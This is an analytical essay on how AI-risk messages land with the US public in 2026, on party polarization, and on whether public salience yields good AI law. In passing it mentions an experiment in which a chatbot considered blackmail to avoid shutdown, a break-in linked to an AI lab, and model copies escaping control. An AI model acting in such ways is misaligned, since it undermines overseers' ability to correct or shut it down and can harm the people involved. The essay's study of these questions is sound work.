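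That October they tested messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is

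score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each message would have appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked a message as most compelling 1,050 times and least compelling 700 times, it would score 0.10.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which also had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest results. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and extinction came last overall. It ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

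The ranking compares the messages only with each other, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would mobilize. Every question has one winner and one loser, which means the scores always average zero. One theme would still come first and another last whether all 18 messages worked well or none did. To measure how well a message mobilizes people, the researchers would have needed a control group that saw no message and a count of how many people in each group acted.

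Three messages per theme is also very few. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, did so badly that the theme would have averaged about zero without it. Better writing might also have improved the extinction messages, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

The study's results count against talking about "existential risk" in the sense of human extinction, but much less against talking about weapons of mass destruction made with AI's help, such as an engineered virus. Messages about these weapons, a standard example of AI catastrophic risk, did noticeably better than messages about extinction. They appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

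Seismic also sorted its survey respondents into 20 groups and recommended several to campaigners, including "World Guardians", who are fairly affluent, follow the news and worry about the wider world. It chose these groups partly because they already tended to vote, sign petitions or protest. That makes them sensible people to approach, but it doesn't show that a message about AI would make them do more.

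### Why did extinction do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, and become defensive when someone reminds them. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself sounds unrealistic. And they engage more with things they can relate to themselves, but an event that has never happened to anyone is hard to relate to.

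All three effects have support in other fields, but the paper says it has no direct experimental evidence of them for AI. Its own results fit them only partly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction should also remind people of death, yet they did better. People without children ranked messages about children second, so a message evidently doesn't have to be about the listener's own family to work.

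YouTube audiences don't seem to avoid videos about death either. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video about an experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first, then got 10 million views after its maker, Drew Spartz, changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". But people who enjoy a frightening video may not want to join a campaign about its subject.

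Another possibility is that people care about extinction but think it's unlikely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought preventing extinction should be a priority and deserved far more resources. But the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and participants thought the chance would have to be higher to justify making prevention the top priority.

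That can't be the whole explanation, because many people who do expect extinction don't prioritize AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% did both. Roughly two-thirds of the people who prioritized AI must therefore have had reasons other than thinking it was likely to cause extinction.

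Helplessness might explain some of this. A parent can take away a phone and a town can refuse a building permit, but most people have no idea what they could do about superintelligence. The Seismic test can't separate helplessness from disbelief or fear of death, because participants chose between messages without being asked why.

The authors' interests give more reason to doubt the paper's advice than to doubt its ranking. Two authors work for Seismic, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Seismic as "marketing veterans now focused on AI safety". Such a group benefits if scientists' warnings have failed and campaigns need professional help with their messages. But its staff also take catastrophic risk seriously, so they had no obvious wish to conclude that the public finds extinction uncompelling.

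### Did concern about losing control collapse?

Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, but campaigners also credit Seismic with finding that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

The steady figure is more believable. Seismic surveyed the five countries only once, in June 2025, so its survey can't show a two-year fall by itself. The 67% must come from an earlier survey, which may have used a different question or different countries. The 36% might also count only the most worried people. If 36% of people were very concerned and another 24% were somewhat concerned, both 60% and 36% would be correct, but comparing the 36% with an earlier figure that counted both groups would make it look as if concern had collapsed when it hadn't.

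"Holding steady" is also a little too confident, because it is based on polls by different organizations. Showing a trend requires asking similar samples the same question more than once.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics make the opposite objection, that extinction stories work too well and draw attention away from biased software, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

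Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

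| Effect of reading extinction headlines | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, weak evidence |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36, weak evidence | +0.07, no clear effect |

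An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of the readers moving up one step on the five-point scale and the rest not changing their answers. That is a modest change, but the readers had read only five headlines.

The −0.42 is the only result that suggests distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, enough that a few would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it disappeared in the larger third study. The effect could still be real in Britain, since half of the participants in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American. Overall, though, the evidence is clearly against the idea that extinction stories make individuals worry less about present harms.

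A parent can worry about both chatbots and extinction, but a legislative committee has to divide its hearing days between them, and a foundation has to divide its budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between individuals and institutions, and notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The experiments also provide little support for messages that lead with extinction. In every group, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it.

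### The case for leading with extinction

Several groups lead with extinction anyway, and some have reached large audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had a total of about 8,000 views, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on similar work. Campaigners can thus buy attention from an audience someone else has built, but view counts don't measure whether viewers did anything afterward. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, said he leaned toward thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us".

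People can change their minds about the risk of extinction if they listen for long enough. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from the unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%. The people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend and already thought the risk was about even, and few voters will go to an evening event about AI.

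Vivid stories may make AI risk more compelling. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study comparing several accounts of harm from AI. An invented story about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent was the most compelling, ahead of real stories from the news. Engagious got a similar improvement when it replaced warnings from company heads with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. It also acknowledged in the script that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

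Engagious recommends first telling people about present problems, such as those affecting jobs and children, then about the break-in, then about future catastrophes, and finally about specific rules. The advice is sensible, but it depends on the listener staying for the whole sequence. Someone who sees only a 30-second advertisement may hear only about jobs.

### What people say and what they do

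Asking people what would motivate them can give the wrong answer. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a climate campaign whose audience said it wanted gentle, polite messages. But when researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better. Seismic's test also relied on people's judgment of what would motivate them.

Willingness to act is also a poor guide to what people will do. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, tested five messages on about 3,500 British adults. All five improved attitudes, and three made people more willing to act. Only the message that protest works changed behavior, raising clicks on a real petition or a tool for contacting Parliament by 2 percentage points. If this result carries over to AI, campaigners might gain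 more by describing a victory, such as a town that stopped a data center, than by making the danger sound more frightening.

Their organization, Social Change Lab, ran a randomized trial of AI messages with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Messages about environmental harms made people most willing to act, those about jobs ranked in the middle, and those about extinction ranked last. Seismic and Social Change Lab used different methods in different countries, so their agreement about extinction is fairly good evidence. Their disagreement about jobs suggests that the best everyday frame depends on the place, the moment or the method. The researchers warned in the trial's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilize people outside it.

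### Do everyday harms lead to the right measures?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should start with everyday harms because the resulting laws can also reduce catastrophic risk. A teenager's suicide might lead to laws on safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, which would also help against more dangerous systems. They compare this to how worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy eventually merged into a single issue, "the environment".

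Voters' existing opinions give this argument some support. In the first round of Engagious's focus groups, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that voters preferred mandatory standards against extreme risks over no regulation (78% to 8%) and over a ban on more powerful systems (66% to 21%). The institute campaigns for regulation, so its wording calls for some caution, but the margins are very large. If most people already favor such standards, campaigners need only enough pressure to make politicians act. Anger about jobs or children could provide it, even if people aren't convinced of the extinction risk.

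The opposing argument is that people push for the remedy they have in mind. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found that voters who saw AI as a massive economic disruption wanted lasting economic stability and a level playing field, neither of which requires testing AI models. Companies can also settle everyday complaints cheaply. A chatbot company that adds parental controls may satisfy most angry parents while it trains a far more capable system. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves acknowledge this danger and say that campaigners would have to deliberately link the two kinds of harm.

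Campaigners can try to avoid the choice by combining frames. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* puts human control, children, privacy and corporate accountability into one platform, which beat a pro-industry alternative by 80% to 10% in the campaign's own poll. But the platform includes so many popular demands that nobody can tell which ones people were supporting. Some supporters would presumably drop the demand for human control if they got the rest.

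Both sides could be partly right, since a message that persuades a smaller share of its audience may still win more supporters if it reaches enough people. Suppose a campaign about jobs reaches 10 million people and persuades 2% of them to support testing the most dangerous systems, which adds 200,000 supporters. A campaign about extinction that reaches 1 million and persuades 8% adds only 80,000. But if the people persuaded by the jobs campaign want a jobs guarantee much more than they want testing, a politician can give them the guarantee and ignore testing.

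An experiment that measured only support for testing would therefore not show which policies people prioritize. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read messages about jobs, children or extinction, then make them choose which of several bills their representative should spend time on. If the messages about jobs or children led more people to choose testing and audits, that would be good evidence for Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy. If those messages moved people only toward age limits and income support, the result would support their critics instead.

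Legislative records could also help. In 2025 California passed one law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Either side could cite these laws, because they passed in the same session but as separate bills. Researchers would need to check whether states that first legislate on children or jobs are later more likely to regulate dangerous systems than similar states that don't, and rule out that some legislatures are just more willing to regulate technology in general. For now, the critics better describe what happens by default, since the spillover depends on someone writing the broader rules into the bill.

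Even a well-designed survey experiment doesn't show how a message holds up against opposition, because respondents read it once and nobody argues back. In a real campaign the industry replies, and the Philadelphia Inquirer reports that pro-industry super PACs already call safety campaigners "doomers" who impede American progress. Engagious did test an optimistic script, and participants found its promises about health, food and tutoring hard to believe, but an opponent with $100 million would probably write a more convincing one.

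The most useful test would take place during a fight over an actual bill. Campaigners could send different messages to randomly chosen districts while the industry was also advertising there, then count the calls to legislators and note which parts of the bill callers mentioned.

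## Would AI risk divide the public by party?

A message about AI risk that appeals to most voters could lose many of them if the parties took opposite sides. The parties hadn't done so by the end of 2026, and worry about AI was still common among both Republicans and Democrats. But Democrats had become more worried than Republicans, and several likely Democratic presidential candidates were attacking Trump over AI.

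### How voters learn which side they are on

Most people have no settled opinion on a new and technical issue, so they take cues from politicians and commentators they trust. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory on this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message, such as news of the Hugging Face break-in, changes someone's opinion only if the person hears it and then accepts it.

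People who follow politics closely hear more political messages, but they are also better at noticing which ones come from the other party. Suppose Democratic leaders warn about AI, and 80% of these attentive people hear the warning. If 40% of the Democrats who hear it and 5% of the Republicans who hear it accept it, the warning changes the minds of 32% of attentive Democrats and 4% of attentive Republicans. Suppose also that only 20% of inattentive people hear the warning, and that they barely notice who is speaking. If 30% of the Democrats who hear it and 25% of the Republicans who hear it accept it, the warning changes the minds of 6% of inattentive Democrats and 5% of inattentive Republicans.

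Party division over AI risk should appear first among people who pay the most attention to politics. When leaders of both parties agree, those people should be the most likely to share the leaders' view. Zaller found both patterns in opinion on the Vietnam War. Attentive liberals tended to support the war in 1964, when most leaders in both parties did, but many had turned against it by 1970, when leaders were divided.

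Voters judge policies partly on their content. In experiments that John Bullock published in 2011, people who learned both what a policy would do and where the parties stood gave the content at least as much weight as the parties' positions. But few voters know what an AI safety bill would do, so they may rely more on their party's position.

Only a few issues change what the parties stand for. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Edward Carmines and James Stimson use race as their main example. In 1964, 82% of Senate Republicans voted for the Civil Rights Act, compared with 69% of Senate Democrats. But the Republicans' presidential nominee that year, Barry Goldwater, had voted against it. Politicians and activists divided by party over race, and ordinary voters followed over the next several years.

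Carmines and Stimson think issues are more likely to have this effect if people can react to them without technical knowledge. People can do that more easily with a data center behind a school than with rules for testing AI models. The claim that AI could kill everyone is also easy to react to, but people can't see that danger in their daily lives.

### How climate change became a party issue

In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In Gallup polls in the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought warming was already having effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans thought so. The gap opened mostly because Democrats became more convinced.

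*Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, concluded that Republican voters grew skeptical of climate change mainly by reacting against Democratic leaders such as Al Gore, rather than by following their own party's leaders. People more often blame Republican politicians and fossil fuel companies for spreading doubt. Merkley and Stecula compared news coverage of climate change with polls over time. Democratic politicians appeared in the coverage more often than Republican ones, and Republican voters grew more skeptical after Democrats' messages became more common.

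That finding should worry anyone who wants Democrats to campaign loudly on AI risk. But Democrats tended to talk about climate change when they were proposing laws, and those proposals gave companies and Republican officials a reason to fight back. Polls and counts of news stories can't fully separate the effect of what Democrats said from the effect of that opposition.

Support from a few prominent Republicans didn't prevent the partisan split over climate change. John McCain, the party's 2008 presidential nominee, wanted limits on emissions, and former House speaker Newt Gingrich made a climate advertisement with Democrat Nancy Pelosi. In 2010, Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who supported a carbon tax, lost his primary, partly because of his views on climate.

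### Three months of statements about AI

Leading Democrats were cautious about AI until September 2026. In late August, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* that likely presidential candidates were avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed pause. Some Democratic strategists feared the party would be unprepared for the issue in 2028.

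In early September Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI. At an event with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, he said he would tell voters, "Here's our plan for safety", and talk about children and jobs. On September 13, in his first response to Amodei's call for a slowdown, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" but said "we can put guardrails" (both reported in Associated Press, *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026).

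Trump's tone hardened within two days. He called the warnings a "HOAX" and himself "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Democrats replied quickly. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wanted inspectors in AI laboratories and an international treaty. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight and "kill switches". Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona called AI "a true existential threat". These statements were about catastrophic risk, which few candidates had discussed when the debate was about data centers.

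Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. Mike Rogers, the Senate candidate in Michigan, called for a slowdown three days after his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, said "We need to all hit pause", so Michigan voters couldn't oppose slowing down AI by switching parties. Senator Susan Collins was much milder and talked of balancing promise and risk. Hashim and colleagues add that in Colorado a political group funded by Trump attacked a Democrat for supporting data centers, even though Trump was defending them.

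Vice President JD Vance took a position between Trump's and Amodei's, telling companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop rather than ask for regulation. Steve Bannon urged Republicans to give AI a higher priority. Both men took the danger more seriously than Trump did, but only Bannon had signed the call for a legal ban on superintelligence.

Other conservatives reacted much as Merkley and Stecula's research would predict. In *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op*, Lyman (2026) found it suspicious that Obama, Kamala Harris and other leading Democrats had started warning about AI within days of each other. Lyman conceded that the warnings might be true, but thought political calculation explained them better. David Sacks suggested they might be an "election-season psyop". These reactions don't show what ordinary Republicans thought, but many of them would learn from such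 commentary that AI risk was a Democratic cause.

By October 30, Democrats were treating public anxiety about AI as a rallying cry for 2028, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Days after his party's midterm losses, Trump told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", and was open to working on them with Democrats. He still feared falling behind China and didn't make clear what level of safeguards he would accept, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

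This was less of a reversal than it looked. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) had reported on September 13 that Trump wasn't against some guardrails. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

### What polls show about the parties

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) shows, using Pew surveys, that Democrats had caught up by June 2025. The table adds two YouGov (2026) polls from before September's events and two polls from that month. One of the September polls is by Politico, described in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026), and the other is from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

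| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% |
| Pew, June 2025 | Same | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Would stop building AI after seeing signs it could destroy humanity | 66% | 55% |
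| YouGov, September 18–21, 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |

Democrats had overtaken Republicans in concern about AI before Obama and Trump began to argue. Colvin reports that in June 2026 Pew again found Democrats more likely to be concerned than excited. Republicans may have become less concerned because a president they trusted was praising the industry, which would fit Zaller's theory. But Democrats' concern had been rising since 2021, when it was 31%, and most of that increase came under a Democratic president.

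The 24-point gap in the last row may come from the question, which counts only the most worried people, rather than from the September argument dividing the public. If 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans thought the risks at least somewhat serious, a question that counted all of them would show a gap of 10 points, even though this one shows 24. Politico's poll, published a few days earlier, found a gap of 11 points. Pollsters would need to repeat the July question to show a real change.

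Neither party had much of an advantage on the issue. In an NBC News poll in March, 20% of voters thought Republicans handled AI better and 19% chose Democrats, lower shares than either party got on any other issue in the poll. The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that reposted the story, quotes a Republican pollster who called AI "up for grabs". Democrats led by only 2 points in the AP-NORC poll in September, even though 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders).

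Democrats who want AI rules may also distrust the government that would write them. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats had more trust in the European Union: 54% of them trusted it to regulate AI effectively, compared with 33% of Republicans. A Democratic senator who worked with Trump on AI rules would have to persuade voters who doubted that Trump would enforce them.

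### Are lawmakers more divided than voters?

In Newsweek's scorecard, lawmakers divided by party mainly on data centers, which divided voters much less. This suggests that voters don't simply follow their leaders, or more Republican voters would have come to accept data centers. Leaders probably have less influence on this issue because people can judge the noise and power bills for themselves. People can't judge the risk of a catastrophe from everyday experience, so they might follow their leaders more closely if the parties divided over it.

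Two parties can have similar average views on AI even when the lawmakers within each party disagree. For example, if half of each party's lawmakers were skeptics, rated 1, and half were boosters, rated 5, both parties would average 3.

| Outcome | Democrats' scores | Republicans' scores | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division between parties | 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 | 1.5 and 4.5 |
| Division within both | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 3 and 3 |
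| Broad agreement | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 |

The last two rows have the same averages, although disagreement is twice as wide in one as in the other. Newsweek rated every sitting member of Congress, so a researcher could use the individual scores to tell the two cases apart. Those scores would still be uncertain on safety, because Congress has held few votes on it and the ratings must depend heavily on public statements.

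### Which outcome would produce lasting laws?

If the parties divided over AI risk, one of them would have a strong reason to campaign on it, which could help make it a mass political issue. But a law that only one party supports is more likely to be repealed. Democrats passed a major climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes, and Republicans repealed much of it in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office.

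Suppose each election, held every two years, has a 20% chance of giving a law's opponents enough power to repeal it. The chance that it survives five elections is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

If both parties had supporters of the law and the chance of repeal were 5%, it would be about 77%.

Division within both parties would make laws harder to pass, because party leaders avoid votes that expose their own side's disagreements. It would also allow unusual coalitions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after several Republicans objected to it. But blocking a measure is easier than passing one, because senators can oppose it for different reasons. To pass a ban on superintelligence, Bannon and the Democrats who want one would have to agree on who enforces it. If they agreed, the law would have defenders in both parties.

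The third possibility is that nearly everyone agrees and little happens. Wilkins argues that neither party was willing to act on voters' distrust of AI companies. Politicians can all support "guardrails" as long as nobody defines them, and voters then can't punish anyone for doing nothing. An alarming event could quickly end the inaction, as the Senate's 80 to 2 vote for a strong ozone treaty suggests. A law with that much support would probably last.

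In late 2026, voters were closest to broad agreement, while Republican politicians were openly divided. The approaching presidential campaign makes division between the parties more likely, especially if Democrats keep presenting AI risk as Trump's failure. Vance could slow this by warning about the danger himself, or speed it up by calling the danger a Democratic invention.

Signs of party division would include a growing gap between the parties' voters on the same survey question, widest among people who follow politics closely; party-line votes on safety bills; and Republicans losing primaries because they had supported a slowdown. If party leaders kept bipartisan bills from reaching a floor vote, that would suggest division within the parties more than between them. If politicians often promised action but introduced no bills, that would suggest the parties agreed but were doing little.

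Researchers could also test for the reaction that Merkley and Stecula describe. They could show people the same rule for testing AI models and randomly assign them to be told that Obama proposed it, that Trump proposed it, or nothing about who proposed it. If Republicans supported the rule much less under Obama's name than when no one was named, Democratic leaders would be reducing Republican support for it by endorsing it.

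## Does mass attention produce good policy?

Public attention can force through a law that an industry would otherwise block, but it doesn't make the law good. The law's quality seems to depend more on what specialists had written before the public took an interest.

A policy's quality depends on how well it fits the hazard, how much expense and harm it causes, and whether officials can enforce it, correct it and keep it in place. Suppose a dam collapses and a legislature responds by fencing off every reservoir. The fences are cheap and easy to inspect, but they don't stop dams from collapsing. Draining every reservoir would prevent more collapses, but it would take away people's water supply. The criteria can also conflict, because letting an agency correct a rule quickly also lets a hostile administration gut it quickly.

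### How alarm produces bad laws

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein explain how a belief about a danger can spread mainly because other people are expressing it. Some people repeat the belief because they assume the others know something, while doubters keep quiet because they don't want to seem heartless. Each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind, so more people come to believe in it.

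Suppose people judge in turn whether a product is dangerous. Each person's own evidence is right 60% of the time, and each hears what the earlier people said. If the first two call the product dangerous, the third should agree even if her own evidence says it is safe, because two opinions outweigh one. So should everyone after her. If the product is in fact safe, the chance that the first two are both wrong is

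0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

and a million people can then agree on the strength of two mistakes.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. Chemicals seeped into basements, residents organized in 1978, and in December 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of serious health harm was weak. In 1987 Environmental Protection Agency experts ranked old waste sites below indoor radon, which most of the public ignored.

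The political scientist Moshe Maor (2012) uses the term "policy overreaction" for measures that do society more harm than good. In 2009 Egypt ordered the slaughter of about 300,000 pigs because of swine flu, although pigs weren't spreading it to people there. The pigs had been eating much of Cairo's food waste, and after the slaughter it piled up in the streets.

An overreaction can also last for years. In *Policy Bubbles* (2014), Bryan Jones, Herschel Thomas and Michelle Wolfe describe governments that keep investing far more in a measure than its usefulness justifies, and crime policy is one of their cases. Crime in the United States began to fall in the early 1990s, but the prison population kept growing until 2009. Defenders of the policy can reply that crime fell partly because more criminals were in prison. To show that a policy is a bubble, a researcher therefore has to estimate what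 it achieved as well as how much the government invested in it.

Nobody has a good estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An expensive slowdown would be worthwhile if it removed a 5% chance of human extinction, but an overreaction if the chance was one in a billion. Theories based on scares also leave out hazards that too few people worried about. Lead in gasoline, for example, harmed far more people than the Egyptian pig cull did. American companies began adding it in 1923, and scientists paid by the industry dominated research on its safety for about four decades.

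The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for the politics of issues that few voters follow. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines one such issue, the rules on hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Lawmakers deferred to managers' expertise, and managers usually got the rules they wanted. They had less control over executive pay, which made headlines. AI companies should have a similar advantage in quiet politics, because they know much more about their models than lawmakers do. But the managers Culpepper studied were fairly united, while AI companies and their executives funded opposite sides in the 2026 elections.

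### The drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating drug prices in 1959. His bill of April 1961 would have required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to license patented drugs to competitors after three years. By June 1962 his opponents in the Senate had removed much of it.

On July 15 the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. Pregnant women in other countries had taken it, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, such as missing limbs. The Senate passed a strengthened version of Kefauver's bill 78 to 0 in August, and President Kennedy signed the law in October.

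The law's most important new rule made companies prove that their drugs worked. But the problem with thalidomide was safety, and Kelsey had held it back under a safety law from 1938. The new rule was included because Kefauver's bill already contained it. His licensing plan didn't survive, since the birth defects gave senators no new reason to vote for cheaper drugs. Other parts of the law were more relevant to the disaster. Companies now generally needed patients' consent to test drugs on them, and could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline to object.

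When the FDA applied the new standard to 3,443 older products, it found 1,051 of them ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman objected in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to 16, and he calculated that patients had lost more than they gained. He probably overstated the law's effect, because the decline had started before 1962. Still, the episode suggests that a crisis can affect which parts of an existing bill survive without leading legislators to write a new one to address it.

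### Ozone, nuclear power and GM food

| | Ozone treaty | US nuclear reforms after 1979 | EU moratorium on GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Good, once tightened | Good: training, instruments, inspectors | Poor: treated all new crops alike |
| Cost | Small compared with the benefits | High for half-built plants | Lost research and choice |
| Enforcement | Trade limits, but feedstocks leak | Inspections, with a near miss in 2002 | Blocked approvals, but not GM animal feed |
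| Correction | Built in and often used | Possible through new agency rules | Slow: looser rules for gene editing start in 2028 |
| Durability | 39 years so far | More than 40 years so far | Five years, though labels remain |

The GM moratorium did worst, and it also followed public demands most directly. With ozone and nuclear power, public alarm put pressure on officials, but specialists chose most of the remedies. That pattern favors giving experts control of the details, but the moratorium may also have done worst because there was no real hazard for it to address. CFCs and badly trained operators were real dangers, while nobody has shown that the GM foods on sale made people ill.

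### Does salience spoil AI policy?

Anton Leicht, in *Seductive Salience* (2026), argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, its politics depends more on the public's general mood than on the merits of any policy. Politicians connect AI to whatever they were already campaigning on. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of corporations, calls for a pause, and Senator Josh Hawley, a longtime critic of technology companies, attacks AI laboratories. Their proposals may then succeed or fail because of inflation, regardless of what AI systems are doing.

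Leicht accepts that some policies need mass politics, such as large-scale redistribution if AI takes people's jobs. He also thinks public attention is good at blocking policies. Nashville artists and listeners to Steve Bannon's *War Room*, for example, could help defeat a moratorium on state AI laws without agreeing on what those laws should require. But he thinks safety rules for the most advanced AI need to be precise, because a slightly wrong rule can have the opposite of its intended effect. If strict rules discourage companies from releasing their best models, the companies may use those models privately, where the public has less influence over them.

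He therefore wants specialists on both sides to agree on such rules before the public gets involved. He concedes that this delays the public's say, but thinks elected representatives are entitled to try first and answer for the result later.

The obvious objection is that companies have little reason to compromise if nobody is pressing them. Leicht replies that they should fear the harsher laws that an angry public might demand later. A company that thinks this way would accept a moderate law now if

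cost of moderate law < chance of harsh law × cost of harsh law

Leicht's strategy relies on the threat of a harsh law, but that threat weakens if campaigners succeed in keeping the issue quiet. Suppose the law would cost a company $50 billion. If the company sees a 30% chance that it passes, it should accept any compromise that costs less than $15 billion. If campaigners keep the issue quiet and the chance falls to 5%, the company should accept only compromises that cost less than $2.5 billion.

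### What the attention of 2026 produced

| Proposal | Effect on catastrophic risk | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | Would slow the growth of computing power | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Would require a way to shut models down | Introduced in July, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models | Not passed |
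| MONITOR Act | Would require approval before release | Introduced on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Would set safety standards and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Local limits on data centers | Little or none | Approved in many places |

Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The bills would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

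The bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction of new AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. That could slow the training of more powerful models, but companies could keep using the data centers they have. If better methods halved every year the computing power needed for a given result, existing data centers could do eight times as much after three years. Leicht calls the proposal incoherent and says even potential supporters defend it mainly as a message. Local bans have even less effect, because a developer can build in another county.

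The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the problem much more directly. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. But a company can't switch off a copy that has escaped to somebody else's computer, and a switch doesn't help if nobody notices that something is wrong.

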